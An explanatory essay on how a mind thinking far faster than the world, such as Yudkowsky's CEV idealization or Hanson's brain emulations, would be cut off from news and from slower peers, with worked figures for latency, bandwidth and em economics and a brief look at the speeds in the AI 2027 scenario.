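# Isolation of a sped-up deliberator from world events and from slower peers

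## What is a sped-up deliberator, and why would anyone consult one?

A sped-up deliberator is a mind that thinks many times faster than events unfold around it, and whose conclusions other people intend to use as guidance. It might be a real machine running a model of someone's brain, or just a hypothetical used to ask what a person would want if they could think about it for a thousand years. Moral philosophers have long used hypotheticals of this kind. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now see a practical use for them. Nobody can write out in advance everything that people care about, so these writers would like to give a very powerful machine the goal of doing what people would want after long reflection.

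### Idealization and the four clauses of CEV

People often idealize each other in everyday life. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because your friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. This is a complete idealization. You imagined your friend with better knowledge of the refrigerator but otherwise unchanged, and you followed that imagined friend's judgment instead of the real friend's words.

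The improvement can also be more time to think. In another of the entry's examples, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Philosophers had versions of this idea well before anyone applied it to machines. The Alignment Forum page on extrapolated volition lists two as the most similar. One is the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. The other is the family of ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which consider what a better-informed version of a person would want.

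Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the basic idea as a definition. The value of a possible world w is a number U(w), which is how good a person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. An AI could in principle aim at U even though nobody, including that person, knows the function. The definition leaves open what the idealized process consists of, and the whole difficulty is now in specifying it.

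The best-known attempt to fill that gap is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004). It proposed that a powerful AI should begin by acting on what humanity would wish under four improvements, but only where the improved wishes of many people agree strongly enough.

"Knew more" is the simplest of the four. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

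The example for "thought faster" is a banana that you plan to reach with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If you spent an extra week on the problem, you would predictably see, and prefer, a method that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. You would need no new information during that week, only time to think about the materials you had on the first day.

The clause about being more the people we wished we were deals with desires that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The last clause, "had grown up farther together", accounts for how people predictably affect one another, because Yudkowsky did not want the AI to extrapolate a person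 making decisions alone in a padded cell.

CEV is a proposal about humankind, but according to LessWrong's entry on the term, people often use it to mean the idealized wants of a single person, without involving an AI. The problems of speed arise either way.

One argument on Arbital for consulting a sped-up deliberator, rather than asking people what they want today, uses the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligent machine and given it their own values, it would have promoted glorious deaths in battle forever. People today may have equally serious errors in their values that they cannot see, and a procedure that lets values improve at least gives them a chance to correct those errors. Another argument is that people with opposed values might accept a common procedure before they know its result, just as two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron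 can agree on the experiments that would settle it.

Neither argument shows that more reflection is always better, and Yudkowsky did not think so. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. In ordinary life, he wrote, a helpful friend should extrapolate your wishes only as far as you would readily agree, and if you have heard the argument and still object, your objection settles the matter. He allowed an AI longer distances, but thought far-off future selves should have a strong power to warn against something and a much weaker power to order it. The Arbital entry adds that CEV is far too hard to be the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. These cautions apply directly to a sped-up deliberator, because a mind that has thought for centuries is likely to be a long distance from the person who began.

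### Speed alone

Yudkowsky stretched "think faster" to include thinking smarter, as with minds that have more neurons, but speed and quality are different improvements. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a better baker, who may bake the same cake sooner or bake a better cake. Bostrom, a philosopher, distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

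This report considers only a change in speed. The deliberator has the same temperament, talents and blind spots as before, but much more time to think. If it were also more intelligent, it might learn more from each piece of evidence or anticipate a colleague's objection, which would make it very hard to tell what problems the speed had caused.

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of units of the deliberator's own time that pass in one unit of world time. Subjective time is time as counted by the thinking a mind does, whatever the clocks outside show, so that

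subjective time = k × world time.

An ordinary person has k = 1. At k = 1,000, a deliberator does 1,000 days of thinking, or about two years and nine months, in one day of world time. The extra week on the banana problem would then take ten minutes of world time, and fifty years of thought would take eighteen days. At k = 1,000,000, the fifty years would take less than half an hour. The practical attraction of a fast deliberator is that somebody who has to decide by next month could have the result of a lifetime's reflection first.

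People disagree about how large k could be. *Max Harms's Shortform* quotes an estimate from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons fire about a hundred times per second, a ratio of at least ten million. If it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, human-quality thinking could still run 10,000 times faster on a machine. A critic, EigenGender, replied that "this is not how any of this works".

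The estimate warrants caution because it compares single components. A brain has billions of neurons active in parallel, and their signals must reach each other in time, so transistor speed alone does not determine how fast a whole emulated mind would run. It is safer to treat factors such as 1,000 or 1,000,000 as round numbers for working out consequences than as forecasts of what engineers will build.

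### What "thought faster" could mean

Taken literally, a sped-up deliberator is a brain emulation running at high speed, where a brain emulation is a detailed computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who has worked out what an economy of such minds might look like, calls one an "em". A fast em would be a machine in a building, with a power supply and a network cable, and would live in the same universe as everyone else but at a much faster pace. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope in part by being very tiny or virtual.

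A sped-up deliberator can also be a simulated person whose surroundings are part of the same program. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. His definition amounted to code that would produce a utility value if someone ran it for an extremely long time. Nobody has to run the code, because the AI is supposed to reason about what the output would be, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number without computing all its digits.

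A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Human minds are fragile* uses the name "explicit" extrapolation for a related method, which is to find out what a person would actually do in a particular "favorable" environment. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, also on LessWrong, objects that people interested in CEV keep leaving the hard work to simulated humans when they could be studying how human decision-making works and how it would improve itself by its own standards. The objection seems fair up to a point, since proposing to ask a simulated person who has had time to think doesn't explain what that person does with the time.

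On the most modest reading, "thought faster" may be shorthand for "had thought longer before answering". This fits Yudkowsky's explanation best. When asked how to extrapolate a person, he described a model of each mind that approximates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge, had you "sit down and think for a year", and watched what your opinions became after fifty years of growing up. His answer specifies how long the person thinks but not how fast. The later Arbital entry does mention thinking as fast as the AI, but its list of directions in which to extrapolate an individual consists of more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and more insight into oneself. Speed is a way to consider more arguments, and a hypothetical person can do that at any pace because nobody is waiting for the answer.

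For the fast em, isolation is a physical consequence of speed. Running the em faster doesn't make events in the world happen sooner or people at ordinary speed answer letters more quickly, and neither does a better network connection. The em's designers can choose its hardware and virtual surroundings, but as long as k is large and the world is not sped up too, each year of the em's own time will contain very little that is new from outside.

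A hypothetical thinker's time is not tied to the world's, so its designer can stipulate a newspaper every subjective morning, a laboratory, a spouse, and argumentative colleagues who all think at the same rate. The thinker is alone with its notes only if the designer specified that or forgot to specify anything else. The two periods in Yudkowsky's explanation differ in whether they allow such isolation. Someone could spend a year sitting and thinking in an empty room, but few people would call fifty years there growing up.

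However, a designer can give a hypothetical thinker only what the designer already has or can predict. Next year's newspaper, for example, would have to come from a model of next year. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can simulate people perfectly, because quantum events will make the copy and the original diverge. He made an exception for people who become uploads on hardware insulated from all measurement of the outside world, so the only deliberator whose course someone could predict exactly would also be completely cut off. He also worried that a very detailed simulation might itself be a person, which gives a designer a moral reason to limit the number of simulated colleagues. If someone actually runs the simulated world to read off the answer, the computer running it is still in the real world, so anything the designers did not load at the start arrives as slowly as it would for an em.

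Evidence about isolated fast minds therefore counts directly against a plan to run ems at high speed and trust their conclusions. It counts against a hypothetical idealization like CEV only to the extent that the designer has given the imagined thinker an em's living conditions. A designer can easily do this without noticing, because a phrase like "think for a thousand years" doesn't specify how the thinker lives during that time.

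Under those conditions, a deliberator could lose access to new evidence. A week of thought was enough for the banana, but Fred could think for a century without learning which box holds the diamond, because somebody has to open a box. The deliberator could also lose contact with other people, above all its unsped peers, the people it would otherwise reason with, who still think at ordinary human speed. Arbital's would-be avenger of the Capulet affair changes his mind about revenge because somebody has a long talk with him.

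## How much news and conversation reaches a fast mind?

Most of the answer follows from the definition of k. If a friend answers a message after ten minutes, a deliberator at k = 1,000 has waited 10,000 minutes, or about 6.9 days. The other entries in the table come from similar multiplication or division.

| | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world day lasts | 50 days | 2.7 years | about 2,740 years |
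| A ten-minute wait for a reply lasts | 8.3 hours | 6.9 days | 19 years |
| 1,000 subjective years take | 20 world years | one world year | 8.8 world hours |
| One subjective year takes | 7.3 world days | 8.8 world hours | 32 world seconds |
| In one subjective second, light travels | 6,000 km | 300 km | 300 m |
| In one subjective second, a link of one gigabyte per second delivers | 20 megabytes | 1 megabyte | 1 kilobyte |

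Conversation breaks down at fairly modest speeds. If a friend takes ten minutes to answer a question, a deliberator at k = 50 experiences a wait of more than eight hours. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so on a phone call the deliberator would hear one word every 20 seconds at k = 50, one every seven minutes at k = 1,000, and one every four or five days at k = 1,000,000.

For a fast mind, waiting also takes up most of the time in any project that depends on other people. A research project might take an ordinary person 1,000 days, with 990 of them spent thinking and writing and ten spent waiting for colleagues to reply. At k = 1,000, the thinking and writing still take 990 subjective days, but the waiting takes 10,000, or about 27 years.

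Descriptions of fast minds tend to leave this out. Nick Bostrom's account of speed superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), emphasizes how much such a mind could get done. At 10,000 times human speed, a brain emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which agrees with the 8.8 hours in the table. The thesis example is more doubtful. A four-hour afternoon at k = 10,000 gives the emulation about four and a half years, which is enough time to read and write, but a supervisor who took a week to comment on a chapter would make it wait 190 years of its own time.

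Bostrom also writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person could watch a dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours. (A fall from one meter takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is more accurate.) The view might be poor. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the effects of faster computing, explains that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor because light keeps arriving at the same rate. If light of intensity I falls on a sensor that takes f readings per second, each reading gets only I/f. An emulation that took as many readings per subjective second as a person does would get a ten-thousandth of the light in each, so the extra readings wouldn't give it proportionally more information about the cup.

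### Light, cables and the person at the other end

Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011) describes how communication would seem slower to a faster mind. For a mind sped up a million times, light would travel only 300 meters in each second the mind experiences, roughly the speed of a jetliner. Cannell concluded that such a mind could talk in real time only with others in the same building, on the same local network. Distant internet sites would be a subjective day or two away, and a gigabyte-per-second connection would feel like an old modem.

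Cannell estimates that messages between distant points on Earth now take 200 to 300 milliseconds, which he considers short enough for real-time conversation. If a fast mind also tolerates a quarter of a subjective second between speaking and hearing an answer, then at a speedup of k = 1,000,000 its partner can be at most 37 meters away, roughly within the same building. At k = 1,000 the limit is 37 kilometers, about the size of a city, and at k = 50 it is 750 kilometers. Financial markets may already offer a mild example of this limit. A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* pointed out that trading machines decide so quickly that they cannot usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometers away, because prices change before the message arrives.

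Cannell's figures for a billion-fold speed-up need correction. He has light moving 300 centimeters per subjective second and three centimeters per tick of a 100-gigahertz clock, but the correct distances are 30 centimeters and three millimeters. In an earlier version of his post, he also put such a mind's experience at 30,000 years per second, until a commenter pointed out that a billion seconds is about 30 years. That error probably explains another still in the post, where he equates ten seconds spent sending a mind across the Atlantic with hundreds of thousands of subjective years instead of about 300. The corrected distances for light strengthen his argument, because a unified mind at that speed would have to be even smaller than the desktop computer case he thought it would have to fit inside.

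Another commenter complained that the post did not distinguish latency from bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, and bandwidth is how much data arrives per unit of time. Cannell does discuss both. A higher k worsens them by the same factor, turning a latency of L into kL and a bandwidth of B into B/k, but the options for improving them differ.

Engineers can keep adding bandwidth. Sandberg cites Nielsen's law, a rule of thumb that internet users' bandwidth grows by 50 percent a year. If that rate continued, it would offset a thousand-fold speed-up in 17 years and a million-fold one in 34. Latency can improve much less, because signals in optical fiber already travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light. Even at full light speed, sending a message to the opposite side of the Earth and getting an answer would take 0.13 seconds, or 37 hours of subjective time at k =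 1,000,000.

A deliberator's isolation from unsped peers, though, comes almost entirely from the time they take to reply. If a friend takes ten minutes to answer and the signals take a fifth of a second, the signals account for one part in 3,000 of the delay. At k = 1,000,000, a perfect connection would shorten a 19-year wait by about two days. Bandwidth is also sufficient for text, since a kilobyte per subjective second is well over a hundred words, much more than anyone reads in that time. The comparison with a modem is therefore a little misleading, because a modem is adequate for letters.

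People who had to wait months for the mail wrote long letters, and a deliberator could do the same. At k = 1,000, it might send a colleague a month's work in one document instead of thirty separate questions. But the colleague would need longer to read it, and every extra hour of reading adds 42 days to the deliberator's wait. Long letters suit the exchange of finished arguments, but are much less useful when the reader needs something clarified after the second sentence.

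### News and the stored library

People reply slowly because they are slow themselves, but news depends on events in the world, and the deliberator's speed affects its supply less uniformly. A daily newspaper would arrive every 50 subjective days at k = 50 and every 2.7 subjective years at k = 1,000. Over 1,000 subjective years, the deliberator would receive 7,300 issues at k = 50 and 365 at k = 1,000. At k = 1,000,000, the thousand years would probably be over before the next issue came out.

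The picture is less bleak if we count everything humanity publishes. Researchers around the world produce about three million papers a year. At that rate, a deliberator at k = 50 has 60,000 new papers to choose from in each subjective year. A mind running 1,000 times faster than the world still gets some news, since it has 3,000 new papers a year, more than most people could read carefully. At k = 1,000,000, the supply falls to three papers a year for all of science.

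But a deliberator usually wants to know something in particular. A specialty that publishes 1,000 papers a year would supply one per subjective year at k = 1,000 and one per subjective millennium at k = 1,000,000. If the deliberator needs the result of a three-year clinical trial, it must wait 150 subjective years at k = 50 and 3,000 at k = 1,000. Reading other papers in the meantime won't tell it whether the drug works. Sandberg similarly argues that a decision can be made only once there is enough information to show that the condition for acting has been met. He thinks fast computers will often have to wait for sensors and communications.

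A stored library avoids this problem, because reading books already copied into the deliberator's own machine takes the same amount of subjective time at any k. At ten hours a book, a million books would provide about 1,140 subjective years of nonstop reading. Cannell thought that copying most of the internet into local storage would be the only workable way for a million-fold mind to use it, but he worried about how long the copying would take. A million books of one megabyte each would take 17 minutes to copy over a gigabyte-per-second link. A mind already running at k = 1,000,000 would experience this as a 32-year wait, which the operators could avoid by loading the books before starting the mind.

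The library would also have to sit in memory much faster than a hard disk, which takes around ten milliseconds to find a piece of data. At k = 1,000,000, the deliberator would experience that delay as nearly three hours. Calculation is a harder problem. Cannell noted that ordinary computers would not seem to get any faster to a mind that runs on the same kind of hardware. A climate model that takes an hour to run would keep the deliberator waiting for 42 days at k = 1,000 and for 114 years at k = 1,000,000, so it would have plenty of time to think about the model but relatively few chances to run it.

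A very capable fast mind might try to speed up the world around it, starting with its own computers. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes an argument for a "speed explosion", which runs roughly as follows. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers quotes the argument from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who has since marked the essay obsolete. Chalmers adds that physical law would stop the process somewhere.

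The series also leaves out manufacturing time. If every generation of chips needed three months of manufacturing on top of the design work, no doubling could take less than three months. Cannell recognized this, writing that even if nanotechnology somehow let engineers replace a generation of hardware in eight hours, a mind sped up a billion-fold would experience those hours as a million years.

### Does delay make cultures drift apart?

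Cannell's larger claim is that long message delays make it harder for a society to hold together. He measures this by dividing the time a message takes to arrive by the time scale of a single nerve impulse, about one millisecond. The ratio was above 10^9 when messengers took months to cross a continent, and it is around 10^2 with today's networks. For fast minds spread over the Earth and using the same networks, it would rise to 10^8 with a million-fold speed-up and close to 10^11 with a billion-fold one.

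He argued that when this ratio is high, new ideas and small changes in belief develop locally much faster than they can spread to distant groups. The groups drift apart, dialects turn into languages, and separate cultures form. Printing, the telegraph and cheap long-distance calls counteracted this drift, and Cannell believed that cultures had recently started to converge, though he admitted that this is hard to measure. His clearest example of divergence is Proto-Indo-European, which he says split into a family of languages over five or six thousand years. A population of fast minds would live through that span in two world days at k = 1,000,000, and in five or six world years at k = 1,000.

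Other writers have tied political breakup to slow messages. Sandberg argues that an empire will lose a province that can raise an army and dig in before news of the revolt reaches the capital and troops come back. The outcome depends on the delay relative to the speed of local change, which is also the idea behind Cannell's ratio. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* attributes the breakup of the Roman Empire partly to failing communications, but says it is unclear how far such cases apply to a future of very fast minds. The article also mentions Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years. A deliberator at k = 1,000 would experience 26 hours without a message as three years of isolation.

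The ratio is worth considering, but the historical evidence for it is thin. Writing, schools, trade and strong governments all spread as messages got faster, and any of them could have helped to keep languages from diverging. Fast minds would also start with a shared library and recordings of each other's speech, which the early speakers of Indo-European languages did not have. A comparable divergence could therefore happen in two world days, but the figure is not a forecast that it would.

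Cannell also compared the million-fold case to the age before the telegraph, giving the Roman Empire and America before the Civil War as examples. This overstates the delay between fast minds. A message around the world would take them two or three subjective days, while the Pony Express needed about ten days to get from Missouri to California. But a fast mind writing to an ordinary person would wait far longer than the comparison suggests. A Roman official might wait months for an answer from a distant province, while the fast mind would wait 19 subjective years for a reply that took ten minutes to write.

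A single deliberator's drift would also be one-sided. Two villages separated by a mountain range both change while they are out of contact. But if one person thinks for 1,000 years at k = 1,000,000, only about nine hours pass for everyone else. Any difference that develops between them comes almost entirely from changes in the deliberator, and the people who asked for its advice have had too little time to follow the steps.

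Cannell also concluded that civilizations of fast minds would turn inward because space travel would seem unbearably slow to them. Several commenters objected. One replied that living a million times longer would probably make up for the impatience. Another said that an electronic mind could slow itself down until a trip to Alpha Centauri seemed acceptably short. A third would sleep for a few milliseconds to avoid the boredom of watching a bullet cross a room.

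These are good replies to an argument about boredom. A mind that can sleep through a wait need not suffer from it, though it gives up its speed advantage while it sleeps. But the replies do little to weaken the case for isolation, which never depended on how waiting feels. An endlessly patient deliberator that kept thinking for 1,000 subjective years at k = 1,000 would still receive only 365 daily newspapers. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, and he suspects that this gives fast systems a reason to talk mostly to other fast systems and minimize their dealings with humans.

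## What does the economics of brain emulations predict about who talks to whom?

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) predicts in detail who would talk to whom in a society of brain emulations, or "ems". He assumes that ems become cheap while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human abilities. He then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to predict how ems would live, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation. Nobody has data on ems, so his forecast is conditional on these assumptions, but he gives reasons why fast minds would choose particular speeds and company.

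In Hanson's scenario, an employer can train one em and copy it a million times. Competition among copies pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Ems work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, mostly in virtual reality, on machines packed into a few hot, dense cities. Hanson expects the economy to double in less than a month and the era to last a year or two, extrapolating roughly from the earlier shifts to farming and industry.

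In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson said that most brain emulations (ems) would be copies of the best few hundred humans. In the book he expects about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, to earn most of the wages.

The typical em, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, runs at k = 1,000. At that speed the era would last 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years, but most ems would experience almost none of it because they are "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire when their task is finished. Many spur tasks take a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds of world time. Even a spur that works a full 12-hour day exists for only 43 seconds of world time, so an ordinary human could hardly answer one question from it.

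Hanson told Klein that ems that continue for longer have a career of perhaps a subjective century, and in his book he puts it at up to a few centuries. After that, he argues, they retire to a slower speed because they can no longer compete with younger ems, since brains become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment. If he is right, a deliberator that thinks for 1,000 subjective years may lose much of its ability to change its mind long before it delivers an answer.

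### What speed costs

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning about cost with two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but about the same amount of memory to store her brain. With c for the price of a year of computing at human speed and m for the price of a year of memory, an em's cost is

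cost per world year = ck + m,

cost per subjective year = c + m/k.

Running an em more slowly saves money until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson estimated from Grace's figures that this would happen at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. An em that had run at the middle estimate since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

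These numbers also imply that memory is a negligible expense at human speed and above, so a subjective year costs practically the same at k = 50 as at k = 1,000,000. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is probably proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. Fifty years of an em's thought would therefore cost about the same whether it took one world year or less than half an hour, so the choice of speed depends on factors other than hardware cost.

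One of them is distance. Hanson says that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals take less time than their reactions, so kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometers of each other. This is stricter than the 37 kilometers worked out earlier because it allows a tenth of a subjective second for the round trip instead of a quarter. Ems up to about kilo-em speed can meet anyone in their city without moving their hardware, but faster ems have to live closer together.

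Economic change, by contrast, favors faster ems. According to Hanson, the jobs of ems slower than kilo-ems would change before their careers ended. At k = 1,000, a career of 100 subjective years takes 37 world days, during which the economy might double once or twice. At k = 50, the same career would take two years and might outlast the em era.

Hanson expects the speeds of brain emulations, or ems, to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below it. Colleagues at different speeds keep each other waiting, and if everyone picked a slightly different speed, few ems would find a partner at their own speed. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have neighboring clusters at about 125 and 8,000 times human speed, and ordinary humans would be more than three steps below them. Cities might divide into districts by speed, and because faster ems have many marks of high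 status, the clusters would become social classes. Hanson had earlier written in *If Uploads Come First* that differences in speed could make emulated people vary greatly.

Hanson also lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures. A plausible reason is that an em deciding to speed up considers its own benefit but not the loss to colleagues who can no longer talk to it.

### Why not speed up the whole team?

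Hanson expects managers to be an exception to matching speeds and run faster than their staff, because a fast em can coordinate more tasks. In one of his examples, a firm has 256 workers and 64 line managers at one speed, and a chief executive who runs 21 times faster and deals only with the line managers. In an online discussion, a skeptic asked why the firm would not instead employ 16 workers, four line managers and an executive, all running 16 times faster than the original workers, to do the same work in the same time.

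| | Fast executive only | Whole team fast |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 256 at speed 1 | 16 at speed 16 |
| Line managers | 64 at speed 1 | 4 at speed 16 |
| Chief executive | 1 at speed 21 | 1 at speed 16 |
| Total computing | 341 units | 336 units |
| Minds to store in memory | 321 | 21 |
| Executive's time per day of a line manager's time | 0.33 days | 0.25 days |

The two firms need almost the same amount of computing. The skeptic thought memory should decide between them, because the slower firm must store about 15 times as many minds. If memory is as cheap as Hanson later estimated, the extra storage hardly matters.

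A defender of the slower firm replied that coordination is hard and a fast boss can prevent failures. The skeptic pointed out that in both firms the executive supervises only the line managers. Another participant added that the difficulty of supervision grows faster than headcount, which favors fewer, faster workers. The slower firm's executive has somewhat more time for each line manager, but the fast team could match this by running its own executive at speed 21.

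The defenders had a stronger argument about distance. Fast ems must live near each other on expensive land, so they would not want to run faster than their work requires. The skeptic answered that even a fast em would have millions or billions of people within reach and could slow down for an occasional distant call. The defenders replied that a task requires particular people. Hardware would probably be specialized for certain speeds, which makes switching less convenient, and most jobs are needed by a certain time, with little reward for finishing much earlier.

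The skeptic's figure of millions can be checked roughly. Suppose the hardware within 15 kilometers of a kilo-em could run 100 billion kilo-ems, so that ten such cities would hold a trillion. An em eight times faster can talk only to those within 1.9 kilometers, an area 64 times smaller, and each partner at its speed needs eight times as much hardware. The number of possible partners therefore falls by a factor of 512, to about 200 million, which is still plenty. At k = 1,000,000, however, the radius is 15 meters and the number of partners falls by a factor of a billion, to 100. Even 100 is an overestimate, because in a tall building most of the hardware would be more than 15 meters above or below. So the skeptic is right about moderate speeds but not about the top of the range.

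Other participants thought that a firm might need many different skills. A company translating a book into 256 languages cannot replace its staff with 16 fast people who know one language each. Participants also disagreed about whether existing computers support the idea of many slow minds. The skeptic said that data centers use nearly the fastest processors available, but someone pointed to chips with several slow cores and to the spread of low-power processors. The skeptic then found that heavily overclocked desktop chips run at about five times the clock speed of slow server chips, and conceded that a 21-fold gap might not be totally implausible.

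The need for different skills seems to be the best reason to keep a large staff, and the lack of reward for finishing early seems to be the best reason to run it slowly. Neither reason explains how the executive copes with waiting. To an executive running 21 times faster than the staff, a ten-minute wait for a reply feels like three and a half hours, but an executive with 64 line managers can turn to the next one in the meantime. A deliberator with one problem and a few trusted critics doesn't have other work to fill the wait.

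### The company a fast em keeps

A kilo-em in Hanson's world would rarely lack company, and would not spend its days mainly with copies of itself. Hanson expects work teams to consist of ems of similar age with diverse thinking styles and sources of information, and he expects ems to avoid having two copies of the same human in one social setting. However, the number of original humans limits how many different people an em can meet. If a trillion ems came from 1,000 humans, each human would have a billion copies on average. An em could keep making new acquaintances for centuries, but once it had met a copy of each human, every new acquaintance would be a variation on someone it had already met.

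Such a society might also produce less argument than its size suggests. Hanson predicts that clans will discourage their members from arguing or competing, for the sake of unity, and that members will bond better if they don't meet directly. Teams in the mass labor markets would begin and end together and socialize mostly among themselves. Ems would also flatter their bosses more and criticize them less than most people do now. Copies might still be able to correct each other's mistakes under better arrangements, but this economy would do little to encourage it.

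Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thought ems would be copied from an even narrower range of people. In a 2016 review on Econlib, he asked why most ems wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, who work constantly, have little personal life and never complain. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people have always varied in how long they work and how readily they submit. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, yet they had enough in common with people today for comparisons to be useful. He expected ems to have enough in common with us too, and thought extreme submissiveness implausible.

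Caplan was not persuaded. In an answer that Hanson added to the Overcoming Bias post *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan wrote that the analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory predicts this. He seems right that the choice matters a great deal, although Hanson's evidence makes the extreme version doubtful. Even the moderate version is a concern for a deliberator, because employers would select the originals for productivity. Hanson expects those selected to be unusually conscientious, agreeable, religious and calm. People who are annoying to employ but good at finding faults in an argument might not be among the thousand.

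Fast ems would seldom see slower minds. A shared virtual space would hide retired ems and spurs by default, though others could ask to see them. Hanson compares retirees to ghosts and suggests that ordinary humans might be in a similar position. Ems would be grateful to humans but would not respect them. Ems would still take exotic trips to cultures that run at other speeds, but these trips would be expensive. A kilo-em that slowed to human speed for an hour's conversation would return to colleagues who had lived through six weeks without it.

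Software developers are the closest match in the scenario to a solitary deliberator. Hanson thinks very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lives building one software system. He also places the very fastest ems at the edges of cities, even though the centers generally host faster ems and those with interconnected tasks. This fits the distance argument, since expensive central land is worth little to someone with nobody to meet.

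Isolation would therefore depend partly on what the deliberator's sponsor wanted. Ems earning close to the cost of their hardware could not afford centuries of unpaid reflection, so someone else would have to pay for it. A sponsor who could wait a year for fifty years of thought could run the deliberator at k = 50, for about the same price as at k = 1,000,000. Physics sets the waiting times at each speed, but sponsors would usually choose the higher speed because of a deadline or impatience.

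### Caplan's missing humans

Caplan also complained that the book barely covers biological humans. He wrote on Econlib that if Hanson were really agnostic about whether ems are conscious, roughly half the book would be about ordinary people, but the actual share is "more like 2%". Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so equal coverage would have made the book very short. Caplan replied on Econlib that this explanation was bizarre, because by Hanson's own account humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight, and a reader would want to know how happy they are, how many children they have and what happens to politics and religion.

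Part of this disagreement is about whose time to count. A human experiences the entire era as a year or two, and a kilo-em experiences it as 1,000 years or more. If a trillion ems ran at k = 1,000 alongside eight billion humans, humans would live less than a thousandth of one percent of all the subjective time, so two percent of the book would be far more than their share. But that calculation counts an em's year the same as a human's, and Caplan doubts that simulated people have experiences at all. He is right that the events he lists would matter enormously to the humans involved, even if the era was short for them.

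A second dispute is over whether ems would rob or kill humans. Hanson had offered a "reasonable hope" that they would not if both groups relied on the same legal and financial systems and ems kept many direct social ties to humans. Caplan replied that even a 0.5 percent chance of expropriation in each generation of ems would come to about 40 percent per human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. With a speedup of k = 1,000 and 25-year generations, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be 18 percent, which is still very high. The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent, and shared laws and institutions might make that assumption false.

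Hanson said he could offer less reassurance than Caplan had taken him to offer. The social ties are a more serious problem, because they have little chance of surviving under Hanson's own account of speed. Caplan expected ems to develop a radically separate identity and social network within a few of their generations. At a speedup of k = 1,000, four generations pass in 37 world days.

Caplan also thinks the world economy will never grow fast enough to double every year, because political, regulatory and resource bottlenecks would multiply as growth accelerated. Hanson replied that a similar argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. If Caplan is right, ems have less reason to be so fast. If the economy doubled once a year instead of once a month, an em could run about twelve times slower and still see the same amount of change during its career, which would move the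 typical speed from 1,000 times human speed toward 80. Ems would still have the same reasons to work at matching speeds and live near their colleagues.

### The speeds in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes fast AI systems that are not copies of human brains. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model it trained. Together they equal 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster. By September the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times faster than people, so "a year passes every week" among them.

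These speeds are far below a kilo-em's. They also measure something different, the rate at which the models produce text compared with human thinking, which a chart in the scenario puts at ten words per second. Compared with human speech, at about 2.5 words per second, the same models would be 200 times faster than people. The chart also includes a trade-off that Hanson would recognize, between running more copies and running each one faster.

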